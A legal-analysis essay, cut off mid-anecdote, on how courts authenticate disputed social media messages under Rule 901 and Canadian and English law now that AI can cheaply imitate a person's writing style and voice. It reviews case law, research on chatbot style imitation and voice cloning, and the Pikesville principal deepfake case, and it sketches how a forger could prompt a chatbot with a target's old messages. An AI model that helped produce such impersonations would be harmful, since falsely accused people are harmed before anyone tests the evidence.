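# How Courts Should Authenticate Disputed Online Speech When Impersonation by AI Is Cheap

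## What must be shown before a denied post counts as evidence?

Authentication is the step in a trial at which a party must show that an item of evidence, such as a contract, photograph or text message, is what that party says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs this step in United States federal courts, and many states use the same or similar wording. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 901 Commentary*, for instance, describes Hawaii's rule as identical to the federal one apart from a single phrase. Lawyers call the party offering the item the proponent and the party resisting it the opponent.

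This step has always been awkward for online speech, because a post carries no handwriting and a user can pick any name. Generative AI, software that produces text, speech or images on request, makes it harder. Synthetic impersonation is the use of such software to pass off words, a voice or images as a particular real person's. Someone can use it to attribute a threat to a person who never made one. It also gives the guilty an excuse, since jurors who know that fakes are easy to make may believe a defendant who calls a genuine message fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend.

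This invented case introduces the rules. Ray Cole and Nina Marsh ran a catering business, fell out, and are now suing each other. A week after someone slashes Marsh's tires, she gets a message on her phone through a social network, from an account with Cole's name and photograph: "The tires were me. Drop the lawsuit or you'll loose more than that next time." Marsh takes a screenshot and goes to the police. A prosecutor charges Cole with making a threat, and Cole says he never sent it.

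### The item, the account and the person

The screenshot counts as evidence against Cole only if the network carried this message in these words, the message came from an account Cole used, and Cole himself wrote it. Attribution means connecting an item to an account, then a device, and finally a person, and it can fail at any of these steps.

The first thing to establish is that the message existed, since anyone with an image editor can forge a screenshot that looks like any other. The best safeguard is the native record, the original data that the phone or the network holds. Gregory Joseph, a trial lawyer and former member of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, wrote a guide for judges before generative AI was a worry. *Authentication* (Joseph, 2015) treats as separate questions what was actually on a website, whether the exhibit accurately reflects it, and whether the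 site's owner is responsible for the content. Joseph adds that a court may want more proof from a party offering the exhibit who has the technical skill and the motive to alter it.

A message from a fake account is real and the network's records will confirm it, but Cole never opened the account. Joseph points out that anyone can create a social media page in someone else's name, that police officers do it fairly regularly, and that instructions are online.

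A hijacked account is harder to spot. The message came from Cole's account, but someone else typed it, perhaps a roommate who knows the password or whoever has the old tablet that Cole never logged out of. This kind of impersonation is older than AI. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) describes the Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl cases, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' names and copied the victims' writing habits to mislead investigators.

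A cloned style or voice is different because it fakes the clues people use to judge authorship. Suppose the person with the tablet pastes Cole's old messages into a chatbot and asks for a threat in the same style, misspelling included, then adds a ten-second voice note imitating Cole. Marsh, who worked beside Cole for six years, would testify in good faith that it was him.

### What the proponent has to produce

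Under Rule 901(a) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), the proponent's evidence must be "sufficient to support a finding" that the item really is the thing he says it is. If the prosecutor claims only that the picture shows what was on Marsh's screen, Marsh can establish that in one sentence of testimony, but the picture would then prove nothing about Cole. The rule's drafters called authentication "a special aspect of relevancy" for this reason, and gave the example of a telephone call in which nobody has identified the speaker. So the prosecutor has to claim that Cole wrote the message and produce evidence to support that claim.

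Rule 901(b) lists ways of doing so, as examples and not as a closed list. Several of them matter for online speech:

- Under 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what the proponent claims. A friend who watched Cole type the message would settle the matter.
- Under 901(b)(3), an expert or the jury can compare the item with an authenticated specimen, such as messages that Cole admits writing.
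- Under 901(b)(4), the proponent can rely on contents, internal patterns and other distinctive characteristics, taken together with the circumstances.
- Under 901(b)(5), a witness who has heard a person's voice can identify it on a recording.
- Under 901(b)(9), the proponent can describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. This is the usual route for a network's automatic logs.

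Most disputes over messages depend on Rule 901(b)(4). According to the drafters' notes, which the United States Code prints alongside *Rule 902*, a message may identify its writer by showing knowledge of facts known peculiarly to him, or by replying to an earlier message that the proponent has authenticated. The drafters added that language patterns "may indicate authenticity or its opposite." If few people knew about Marsh's tires, the first sentence of the message is evidence of this kind, though it is weaker if she had posted about them.

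The notes on telephone calls, written half a century ago, apply well to direct messages. A caller's statement of who he is does not authenticate the call, and the proponent needs more evidence, such as its content, a recognizable voice, or a reply. An account name is likewise only the sender's claim about who he is. Joseph reports the same approach for newer media, where an email address, phone number, or social media account name alone is typically insufficient. The extra evidence might be a nickname, an emoji habit, a detail from private life, a forensic review of the suspect's devices, or the suspect's later appearance at the meeting the message had arranged. Courts have differed over how much of this evidence to require in social media cases.

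Under Rule 902, some items are self-authenticating, so the proponent needs no outside evidence to get them past this step. These include official publications and newspapers. Business records (902(11)), records that an electronic system generates (902(13)) and data copied from a device (902(14)) also count if a qualified person certifies them and the proponent gives the other side notice and a chance to inspect. For copied data, the certificate usually rests on a hash value, a string of characters that an algorithm computes from a file's contents. If the original and the copy have the same value, they are almost certainly identical. Certification authenticates the record but does not establish who wrote its contents. The drafters' notes to *Rule 902* give the example of a plaintiff in a defamation case who certifies a printout of a webpage. The defendant can still object that he did not put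 the statement there. A defendant can make the same objection about a file on his hard drive. A matching hash also does not rule out a forgery that was already on Marsh's phone, because an exact copy of a fake image has the same hash as the fake.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The rules divide preliminary questions between judge and jury and apply two different thresholds. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege exists and whether evidence is admissible. The rule gives no standard of proof, but in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) the Supreme Court held that the judge must find the relevant facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely than not. Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on some other fact. The proponent of such evidence need only offer enough proof for a jury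 to find that fact.

Authentication falls under the lower threshold, the reasonable juror test. The Supreme Court described this test in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). The judge looks at all the evidence in the case and asks whether a jury could reasonably find the fact by a preponderance of the evidence. She does not weigh credibility or decide whether the fact is true.

Suppose Marsh testifies that she and Cole had used this message thread for months, and Cole testifies that he lost his tablet in the spring. Even if the judge finds Cole more believable, she must let the jury see the message, because a reasonable juror could believe Marsh. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), a trial judge found the government's witnesses credible and excluded a defendant's birth certificate as not genuine. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the judge erred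 by weighing the witnesses' credibility. The UNC School of Government's *Key Concepts*, which advises North Carolina prosecutors, calls the burden under that state's Rule 901 "quite low" and suggests reminding the judge of it if necessary.

The rules on copies support the same conclusion. Rule 1001 treats any readable output of electronic data as an original if it accurately reflects the data. Rule 1003 admits a duplicate on the same terms as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make admitting the duplicate unfair. If Cole claims the message never existed, Rule 1008 leaves that question to the jury.

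The drafters gave facts of this sort the easier test because a letter purporting to come from a person proves nothing against him unless he wrote or authorized it, so its relevance is "conditional." The legal scholar Ron Allen argued in 1992 that conditional relevance is a myth, because all evidence is relevant only through some further premise. Daniel Capra, a law professor and reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to the federal rules, largely agrees. In April 2026 he presented two possible changes to the committee. One would write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a). The other would remove the language of condition from Rule 104(b) and apply the reasonable juror test to every question of relevance. Neither would make Cole's message harder to admit, since Rule 901(a) itself sets the low threshold. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would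 raise the threshold for some items that the opponent shows may be AI fabrications.

Under Rule 403, a judge may also exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A vicious message with thin evidence of authorship is a natural candidate for exclusion, because it proves little and may greatly anger the jury. But the rule favors admission, because the danger must substantially outweigh the value.

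### The same fact again, under the hearsay rule

Authorship comes up again under the hearsay rule, possibly at a different threshold. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts, and courts exclude it unless some rule lets it in. The threat in Cole's message is not hearsay, because the prosecutor offers it because sending it is the crime, not to prove that what it says is true. But if the prosecutor uses "The tires were me" to prove that Cole slashed the tires, he is offering those words for their truth.

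If the words are Cole's, Rule 801(d)(2)(A) solves his problem, because a party's own statement is not hearsay when offered against that party. An amendment to Rule 801 that the U.S. Supreme Court ordered to take effect on December 1, 2026 concerns a witness's earlier inconsistent statements and does not change this provision. Capra's memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes a split among the federal appeals courts over who decides whether the words are the party's own. In *United States v. Gil* (1995), the Ninth Circuit left the issue to the jury once the government had made a basic showing, as for authentication. In *United States v. Brinson* (2014), the Tenth Circuit required the government to satisfy the judge that the defendant more likely than not made the statements, which Capra thinks is the correct reading.

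Because of this difference, a court may treat two parts of one message differently. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Cole wrote the message, but accepts that a reasonable juror could put the chance above half. Under either decision, the threat goes to the jury. Under *Brinson*, "The tires were me" is not admissible as proof of who slashed the tires, and if Cole asks, Rule 105 requires the judge to tell the jury not to use it that way. Under *Gil*, the jury may consider the threat and also use "The tires were me" as proof of who slashed the tires.

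### From admissibility to weight

Admitting the message means only that the jury may consider it. The jury then decides how far to believe it, and Rule 104(e) preserves each side's right to present evidence on that question. Cole can still call the roommate, show that he reported the tablet missing, or hire an expert. To convict him in a criminal trial, the jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that he sent the threat, a far higher standard than the one for admitting the message.

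Weight can be put in numbers, and forensic scientists often use the likelihood ratio to do it. This is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio above 1 favors the first hypothesis and a ratio below 1 favors the rival. A ratio of exactly 1 does nothing, and such evidence would fail Rule 401, under which relevant evidence must make some fact that matters "more or less probable." The ratio combines with everything else in the case by a simple rule:

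prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Say the other evidence in Cole's case puts the odds that he wrote the message at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. Now consider the misspelling, "loose" for "lose." Cole makes this slip in 60 percent of the messages where he uses the word, and other people who might have written the message make it 5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. The odds move from 1 to 4 to 12 to 4, which is 3 to 1, or 75 percent. (The ratio of 12 does not mean that the odds are 12 to 1 that Cole wrote it. That common mistake leaves out the prior odds.)

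This calculation assumes that nobody was imitating Cole. Suppose instead that half of the people who might have written in his name would have copied his habits and made the same misspelling as often as he does. The chance of seeing "loose" from someone other than Cole then rises to 32.5 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.8, and the probability that Cole wrote the message is about 32 percent. The misspelling is still relevant and admissible, but it is much weaker evidence that he wrote the message.

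### What it takes to imitate a private person

How far the ratio falls in a real case depends on how many people could imitate the accused, and how well. Imitating someone's writing takes little effort. Gupta and Ishihara, of the Australian National University, simulated what a wrongdoer without technical skill would do. They gave six commercial chatbots three product reviews by one Amazon reviewer, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of 600 to 900 words in the same style on a different kind of product. They did this for 100 reviewers, with a bare prompt and with a longer one that described features of style and forbade copying. They then ran the results through authorship software. Given one pair of genuine reviews by the same author and one pair by different authors, this software would rank the same-author pair as the likelier match about 96 times in 100.

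Most of the imitations failed. The software attributed to the target 32.5 percent of the texts by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 percent of those by Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5 percent of those by Grok 4.1 Fast, and none by the other three models. The longer prompt made little difference. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under the bare prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences copied exactly from the samples, compared with 58 exact repeats between different reviews by the same human authors. Copying can help a forger, because a victim will recognize the recycled phrases, but an examiner with the target's old posts can find the source sentences.

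Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 most consistent reviewers in their pool, and people who write consistently were easier to imitate, so an average person may be somewhat harder to imitate than these reviewers were. But a disputed threat is often a dozen words long, which gives software very little to measure. The six models also date from January 2026 or earlier, and the researchers want the test repeated as models improve.

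Older models did worse with casual writing. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models such as GPT-4o five samples from each of more than 400 ordinary writers, plus a summary of what the new text should contain. The models came fairly close to a person's style in news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts, which are closer to the speech that ends up in court. More samples helped only a little.

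Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks, using openly available models, fooled authorship software in up to 78 percent of impersonation attempts. They also cite work in which human readers failed to notice imitations of individual authors. The second finding matters more for Rule 901, because the person who vouches for a message at trial is usually someone like Marsh.

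Imitating a voice takes less material than imitating a writing style. *MimicLM* (2026) describes a voice imitation system that needs a three-second recording of the target, which is shorter than most voicemail greetings. *De-AntiFake* (2025) reports that attackers can use commercial cloning services or open-source models without special expertise. The open-source models are free to download, so beyond the recording an attacker needs only a computer and some time.

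Listeners often fail to detect cloned voices. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) summarizes an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, with clones that commercial tools made from a few seconds of audio. Listeners recognized an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of the time they took the clone and the real speaker for the same person. Someone who has known Cole for years may do better than these listeners, but Rule 901(b)(5) does not require long acquaintance. Under the drafters' notes, a witness may identify a voice even if she first became familiar with it after the disputed recording, and a detective who interviewed Cole once could identify Cole's.

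## How much proof of authorship have courts asked for?

American judges began regularly applying Rule 901 to social media around 2010, and at first they disagreed about how much proof to require. Maryland's highest court worried about impostors and wanted more than a name and photo on a page. Texas's highest criminal court was willing to infer authorship from the page's contents. Most courts have since taken the Texas view, and Maryland has largely joined them. Judges settled most of this before software could imitate a stranger on request, so the facts that persuaded them need to be reexamined.

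### A photograph, a birthday and a threat

Antoine Griffin stood trial in Maryland for a fatal shooting at a bar. An important prosecution witness said he had been threatened by Griffin's girlfriend, Jessica Barber, and the prosecutor offered a page printed from the social network MySpace to support his account. The profile described "Sistasouljah," a 23-year-old woman from Port Deposit. It had Barber's birth date, a photograph of a couple who looked like Barber and Griffin, and a warning that "snitches get stitches." Barber had already testified, but the prosecutor had not asked her about the page. The state relied instead on a police sergeant who had printed it and recognized the photograph and birth date. The trial judge called the evidence weak but admitted it.

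In *Antoine Levar Griffin v. State of Maryland*, Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial. Judge Battaglia (2011) reasoned that anyone can open an account in another person's name or get hold of a password, so a photograph, a birth date and a home town did not show that Barber had made the profile or typed the threat. She suggested that the prosecutor could ask Barber whether she wrote it, search her computer for traces of the profile and the post, or get records from MySpace that tied both to her. In a footnote, she distinguished private messages because they go to a chosen recipient rather than the whole world.

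Judge Harrell and one colleague dissented. He would have asked only whether a reasonable juror could find that Barber made the page, and he thought a juror could, since the record suggested no motive for anyone else to fake it. He called the majority's worries "technological heebie-jeebies" and wrote that they affected how much weight the jury should give the evidence, not whether the court should admit it.

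The Texas court considered a similar objection the next year. Someone in a line of cars had shot and killed David Valadez on a Dallas freeway, and witnesses disagreed about what Ronnie Tienda, a passenger in one of the cars, had done. Valadez's sister found three MySpace profiles that she believed were Tienda's. MySpace's records listed the account holders as "ron Mr. T" and "Smiley Face," and Tienda's nickname was Smiley. The records also showed the internet addresses used to sign up, but nobody traced those to him.

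The prosecution relied on the contents of the profiles rather than any of Maryland's three methods. The profiles had photographs of a man with Tienda's tattoos, including the number 18 on the back of his head, and one page played the song from Valadez's funeral. The account holder complained of spending a year on an electronic monitor, and Tienda was wearing one while he awaited trial. The account holder also accused someone named Hector of snitching, and a man named Hector testified against Tienda.

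Judge Price, writing for a unanimous court in *Tienda v. State* (2012), found "ample circumstantial evidence" that Tienda was behind the three accounts. He accepted that Tienda could conceivably be the victim of "some elaborate and ongoing conspiracy" whose members had stolen his self-portraits and followed his life closely, but he left that theory for the jury to assess. Tienda's lawyer fairly pointed out that Valadez's family and friends knew many of the same facts. The conspiracy theory was still hard to believe, because somebody would have had to collect all that material and keep up the pretense across three accounts.

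### Delaware chooses, and a federal court finds a limit

Two years later the Delaware Supreme Court had to choose between these approaches. Tiffany Parker and Sheniya Brown had fought over messages about a man they both liked, and Parker was charged with assault. She claimed self-defense, and prosecutors offered Facebook posts in which the writer gloated over a fight. The posts carried Parker's photograph, the name "Tiffanni Parker" and the date of the fight. Brown testified that she had seen them through a mutual friend and reposted them.

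Ridgely (2014), in *Parker v. State*, upheld the admission of the posts and the conviction. He wrote that the rules allow any form of proof and leave the final decision on authenticity to the jury. He also made Maryland's approach sound stricter than it was by describing its three methods as the only ones that state accepted. Battaglia, writing for the Maryland court, had offered them as possibilities and expected others to develop. The proof that Parker wrote the posts was also weak. Brown's testimony established where she had seen them but not who typed them, and she knew about the fight as well as Parker did.

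Some scholars thought most courts were wrong. In *The Social Medium*, Miller and a law student (2014) responded to the Delaware decision by arguing for a stricter standard for social media than for other evidence.

Later in 2014 a federal appeals court held that a social media page failed the ordinary standard. Aliaksandr Zhyltsou was charged with sending a forged birth certificate by email. Only one witness, Vladyslav Timku, directly tied him to the sender's address, which began with "azmadeuz." Timku was cooperating with prosecutors after pleading guilty to crimes that included identity theft and impersonating a diplomat. At the end of the trial the government produced a profile from VK, a Russian social network, that showed Zhyltsou's name, photograph and workplaces and listed "Azmadeuz" as his Skype name. The agent who printed it had never used VK and did not know whether the site checked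 its users' identities.

The prosecutors first offered the VK page merely as something the agent had seen online, but in closing they told the jury that it was Zhyltsou's "own Russian Facebook page." Livingston (2014) threw out the conviction in *United States v. Zhyltsou*, which lawyers cite as *United States v. Vayner* after a co-defendant. Nothing apart from the page suggested that Zhyltsou had a VK profile. Timku and probably others knew everything on the page, and some of them might have had reason to fake it. She compared the page to a flyer found on the street with Zhyltsou's contact details on it, which no judge would attribute to him without further proof.

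Livingston doubted that online evidence needs extra scrutiny, but she did not have to decide because this page failed the usual test. She pointed to a particular person who had the knowledge to make the page and a possible motive. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned similarly in an older case, *United States v. Jackson* (2000). A woman accused of mailing racist packages to herself offered web posts in which white supremacist groups claimed responsibility for the packages. The court upheld the exclusion of the posts because she was a skilled computer user and had not shown that the groups, rather than she, had posted them.

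### Maryland's three appeals

Maryland's court decided three cases together in *Albert Sublet IV v. State of Maryland* (Battaglia, 2015). It adopted the reasonable juror test, quoting Livingston at length, but did not formally overrule *Griffin*.

In the first of the two cases where the court admitted the evidence, Tavares Harris was accused of a shooting at a Metro station in Rockville. The day before, someone had punched his friend Keon. That evening, in private Twitter messages, the user "TheyLovingTc" and a friend planned to "avenge keon." Police recovered the messages from an iPhone in Harris's bedroom, but the phone held the friend's side of the conversation, so it showed when messages from TheyLovingTc had arrived but not who wrote them. Another member of the group identified the username as Harris's, and the profile picture was of him. The court gave most weight to the author's knowledge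 of the plan. Seven people had gathered at the house where the group discussed a shooting, the messages followed within hours, and the shooting took place the next day. The judge then admitted two public tweets from the same account because they were posted within minutes of the private messages.

In the other case, Carlos Monge-Martinez had stabbed his former girlfriend, Dorothy Santa Maria, and claimed self-defense. While she was in the hospital, she received Facebook messages in Spanish from "Carlos Monge" that asked her forgiveness and said he had been carried away by anger. The court listed the few people who knew about the stabbing at that point as the two of them, her boyfriend, two neighbors and the emergency responders. After the messages, Monge-Martinez also called her, left a note in Spanish in her apartment, and wrote to her the next month asking forgiveness again. These later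 acts are the best evidence in any of the three appeals because they came from him outside the disputed account.

Albert Sublet, on trial for assault after a fight, failed to get a Facebook conversation admitted as evidence. He said that Chrishell Parker, one of the women involved, had started the fight. His lawyer showed her four printed pages of the conversation, which had seven participants. She agreed that she had "said those things" and that the name and picture on the posts were hers. On a second look, she denied writing the posts on the last page, including one that called someone's boyfriend "a dead man walkn." She said she had given her password to other people, including a friend she called Shanika. Sublet's lawyer pointed out that Shanika was also in the conversation and asked whether Shanika had been talking to herself.

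The trial judge excluded all four pages, and the high court agreed, citing the witness's denial, the shared password, and the lack of a clear link between the first page and the fourth. Judge Adkins and two colleagues dissented. They thought most jurors would read the fourth page as a continuation of the first, where the witness admitted threatening Sublet's girlfriend, and would conclude that the boyfriend described as doomed was Sublet.

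The dissenters have the better argument. Under the reasonable juror test, a judge does not decide which of a witness's two answers to believe. Yet the trial judge said he did not find a sufficient basis for reliability "by a preponderance of the evidence," the language of the higher threshold. The majority treated the denial as undermining admissibility, which few courts would now do. If a denial were enough to exclude a post, every defendant could keep out his own posts by denying he wrote them.

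### An unfriending and a pair of screenshots

Five years later Maryland's court applied the test to the removal of a Facebook friend. Two armed men tried to rob a liquor store, and the owner shot and killed one of them, Claude Mayo. The other man escaped. Facebook's records showed that an account called "SoLo Haze" unfriended Mayo the next day. The prosecution said that the account belonged to Hayes Sample and that he was trying to distance himself from Mayo.

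*State of Maryland v. Hayes Sample* (Watts, 2020) upheld the admission of evidence that a Facebook account linked to Sample had unfriended Mayo. The "Haze" in the account's name sounds like Hayes, its email address began with "mrsample," and its friends list included a friend whom Sample planned to call as a witness. Sample disputed that he had done the unfriending, but the court pointed to his motive, the timing, and the fact that Mayo was the only one of 175 friends removed in the seventeen days the records covered. The state had to meet the reasonable juror test, not rule out every other possibility. The prosecution had a stronger case against Sample than against Griffin because Facebook had supplied the records and a certificate.

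In the New Mexico case, one of the two people in the conversation supplied the screenshots. Jeremiah Erickson, 19, said a 17-year-old girl, whom the court calls Jesenya O., had driven off in his car after an evening out and wrecked it. She said he had been drunk and she had walked home. Erickson produced two screenshots of Messenger exchanges from the next day, in which someone using an account with her name and photograph apologized, blamed alcohol, and asked whether he had called the police.

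An intermediate court excluded screenshots of Messenger messages attributed to a girl, partly because their contents were not so confidential that only she could have written them. *State of New Mexico v. Jesenya O* (Zamora, 2022) rejected that test. It is enough that few people know the facts in the messages, and the fewer who know them, the stronger the inference that she was the author. Erickson could also testify that he and the girl had talked on Messenger for weeks and arranged to meet that way, and that he had continued to see posts from the same account for months. Whether someone else had used her phone, as she suggested, was a question for the jury.

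The result follows from the rule, but the point about knowledge deserves some caution. Erickson was one of the few people who knew what had happened, and he had his own version to defend. The knowledge shown in the messages makes a stranger an unlikely author, but it doesn't show which of the two people in the car wrote them. In *Vayner*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that sits in New York, counted Timku's knowledge against the page, while the New Mexico court counted the small size of the group in favor of the screenshots. This is partly because Erickson could describe a long history with the account and the girl did not argue that he had forged the messages. If she had, her phone or Facebook's records would have been much better evidence than his screenshots.

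Maryland's highest court, now called the Supreme Court of Maryland, extended the test to video in *Mooney v. State* (2024). The defense objected to the prosecution's surveillance footage of a shooting, arguing that no witness could vouch for everything it showed and that nobody had explained how the camera system worked. The court held that the victim's account and the surrounding circumstances let a reasonable juror find the footage accurate. It acknowledged concern about deepfakes (recordings, images or text made with AI and presented as real) but kept the existing rule. The dispute was over missing testimony, so the court did not have to address actual signs of fabrication.

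### Does possible forgery go to weight?

These rulings reflect a disagreement about what juries do with doubtful exhibits. Judges who take the strict view point to how easy it is to pose as someone online. In *Commonwealth v. Williams* (2010), Massachusetts's highest court held that the trial judge should not have admitted messages from the MySpace account of a murder defendant's brother, which urged a witness not to testify. Nobody had testified about how secure the account was or who else could use it. Strict judges also fear that an object persuades people of more than it proves. Battaglia took an example from John Henry Wigmore's classic treatise on evidence, in which a witness says that Roe stole Doe's horse and then has the horse led into the courtroom. Jurors who see the horse tend to believe the rest of the story, though its presence doesn't show who took it. Similarly, a screenshot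 with a defendant's name and face on it can persuade jurors that the defendant wrote the post without showing who did.

Courts that take the permissive view reply that forgery is old and that courts have always handled it under Rule 901. Zamora quoted a South Carolina court's remark that "history has shown a quill pen can forge as easily as a keystroke," and added that requiring particular kinds of proof would keep reliable evidence from juries. Price noted that a prosecutor may be unable to use the first of Battaglia's methods, questioning the purported author, when that person is the defendant. A private litigant or a defendant like Sublet may also be unable to search a suspect's computer or get records from a social network.

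The permissive view is the right reading of Rule 901(a), which makes no exception for the internet. But the quill pen argument is weaker than it looks, because forging a letter well enough to fool the recipient took skill and time. Sending the question to the jury helps only if the jurors have some basis for deciding it. They could judge Tienda's conspiracy theory by asking who would go to that much trouble, but generative AI reduces the trouble involved in impersonation.

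### The facts courts accept, and which ones a model can copy

Price's opinion lists many earlier cases, sorted by what had persuaded the judges. The table lists the kinds of fact that have persuaded courts, including those from the decisions above, with an assessment of whether someone who gives a model the target's public posts could reproduce each one.

| Fact | Where it counted | Could a model reproduce it from public posts? |
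|---|---|---|
| Name, photograph, home town | *Parker*, *Jesenya O.*, though only alongside other facts | Yes, and copying them needs no model |
| Nickname, slang, usual language | *Tienda*, *Monge-Martinez* | Mostly, if the person uses them in public |
| Photographs of the person in fitting surroundings | *Tienda* | Increasingly, with image generators |
| Knowledge of a private or very recent event | *Harris*, *Monge-Martinez*, *Jesenya O.* | No, but a forger who knows the facts can supply them |
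| Replies that fit an earlier exchange | *People v. Downin* (Illinois, 2005) | The tone, yes; private references only if the forger has the earlier messages |
| Later conduct that matches the message | *United States v. Tank* (2000), *Commonwealth v. Amaral* (2011) | No |
| The person's own admission, or a witness who saw the typing | *Bobo v. State* (Arkansas, 2008), *Massimo v. State* (Texas, 2004) | No |
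| Records from a device or a network | *Sample*, *Clevenstine* (New York, 2009) | No |

A defendant's later conduct is the hardest evidence for a forger to arrange, because an impostor cannot make the defendant show up for a meeting. In *Tank*, witnesses set up a meeting with the person behind a chat room name, and Tank came. In *Amaral*, the defendant answered when the investigator called a number given in one email, and he appeared at the place and time mentioned in another. Records can also be strong evidence of authorship. In *United States v. Encarnacion-Lafontaine* (2016), the government showed that someone had used the Facebook accounts from computers near the defendant.

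Private knowledge is harder to judge. Ray Cole denies sending the threat. If only Cole, Nina Marsh, Cole's roommate and a neighbor knew about the slashed tires, the mention of the tires excludes almost everyone else but doesn't show which of the four wrote the message. Until recently the writing style might have helped, since the roommate would probably not have sounded like Cole. Now the roommate could give a chatbot the facts and a folder of Cole's messages, and have it write the threat in Cole's style. Software might still detect the imitation, as it usually did for Gupta and Ishihara, but Marsh can rely only on her own sense of how Cole writes.

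So the AI risk is greatest where the evidence consists of style and facts that an insider would know, as it does for many messages between former partners, relatives and colleagues. The evidence in *Harris* would hold up less well now. Seven people had been at the house, a friend could identify the username, and an image of Harris was easy to get. A new account with a similar name would have been detectable, but someone with access to the real one could have written the messages. Harris may still have written them. Nobody seems to have suggested a specific person who might have wanted to frame him, and the likelihood ratio depends on how probable it is that such a person existed.

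### Canada, and England and Wales

Canada's test looks much like the American one. Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act requires anyone offering an electronic document to prove its authenticity "by evidence capable of supporting a finding" that it is what it purports to be. In *R. v. Hirsch* (2017), Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal treated this as a low threshold and upheld the admission of screenshots of Facebook posts, which was a separate question from whether the accused wrote them.

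The Act adds a separate requirement about the reliability of the record. Under section 31.2, a party can usually meet it by proving the integrity of the system that recorded or stored the document. Section 31.3 presumes that integrity in certain situations, unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as when evidence suggests the device was working properly or when the opposing party made or stored the record. A working phone will accurately store a message from an impostor, so these provisions do little for someone in Cole's position.

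In *R. v. C.B.* (2019), Ontario's Court of Appeal found that a trial judge should not have rejected text messages on speculation about tampering. In *R. v. Aslami* (2021), it overturned convictions that rested on text and social media messages, and warned trial judges to examine such evidence rigorously because people have many ways to make it look like something it is not. The two decisions are compatible, since a message can meet the low threshold for admission and still be too doubtful to support a conviction.

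England and Wales have no equivalent of Rule 901. For criminal trials the usual starting point is *R v Robson* (1972), in which two London detectives accused of corruption challenged tape recordings of their conversations. The judge asked whether the prosecution had made a prima facie case that the tapes were original, meaning one with enough evidence to succeed if nobody rebutted it. This included an account of where the tapes had been since they were recorded. The jury then decided whether they were genuine. Section 133 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets a party prove a statement in a document with a copy, "authenticated in whatever way the court may approve," which gives judges wide discretion over screenshots. A judge may also exclude prosecution evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair.

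In English civil courts, by contrast, a party is taken to admit that a document disclosed to him is authentic unless he serves a notice requiring the other side to prove it at trial. Rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules requires him to serve the notice by the deadline for witness statements, or within seven days of disclosure if that is later. If Marsh sued Cole in London and disclosed her screenshot, Cole would have to serve the notice in time or be taken to admit that the screenshot was authentic.

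## How do fabricated messages get innocent people accused?

In all of these appeals, a judge heard both sides before ruling on the exhibits. A person framed with a fake message is usually harmed much earlier, because employers, police officers and grand juries act on evidence that nobody has yet contested. The accused can lose a job or spend a night in jail before anyone examines the evidence.

### A principal's voice

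On January 17, 2024, people in and around Baltimore began sharing a recording in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. The voice complained about Black students and their test performance. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) report in *‘Life will never be the same’* that an Instagram page about local crime with 261,000 followers carried the recording. According to the police account quoted in WMAR's *Man sentenced for framing school principal with AI, federal trial still pending*, Eiswert believed that AI had produced the recording, insisted that he had never said or thought such things, and named the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, as the likely culprit.

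His denial changed little at first. The school system removed him from the school, and people threatened him with violence. According to the charging documents, an unfamiliar email account had sent the clip to Darien and two other staff members. One of the other two forwarded it to a student she expected to spread it. Most listeners therefore got the recording from someone who believed it, and they could not tell where it had started.

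Police said Darien had a motive because Eiswert had been looking into his handling of school money. Records for the email account led detectives to Darien. They also found that he had used the school's network to reach OpenAI's software (Lapin, 2024, *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal*). An analyst under contract to the FBI found traces of AI-generated speech in the clip, with background noise added afterward. A second analyst, at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together. Police arrested Darien on April 25, fourteen weeks after the clip appeared.

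The criminal case took another year. Newsday reports that Darien entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanor count of disrupting school operations, acknowledging the evidence against him without directly admitting guilt. The judge gave him four months in jail. The original charges had included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. No jury decided how he made the clip, but the email records, the network logs and the two analysts' findings are strong evidence that he made it with AI. Eiswert sued the school system and Darien and later settled, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Pikesville High School* page.

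Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, warned in Fortune (2024) that "everybody is vulnerable to attack, and anyone can do the attacking." But few victims can expect the investigation that Eiswert got. His case made national news, and two forensic analysts examined one short recording.

### A text message and a no-contact order

In November 2024, Melissa Sims called the police to her home in Collier County, Florida, and said her boyfriend had ransacked it. He told deputies that she had punched, scratched and kicked him. She says he slapped and scratched himself. The deputies arrested her for battery, and the judge who set her bond ordered her to have no contact with him.

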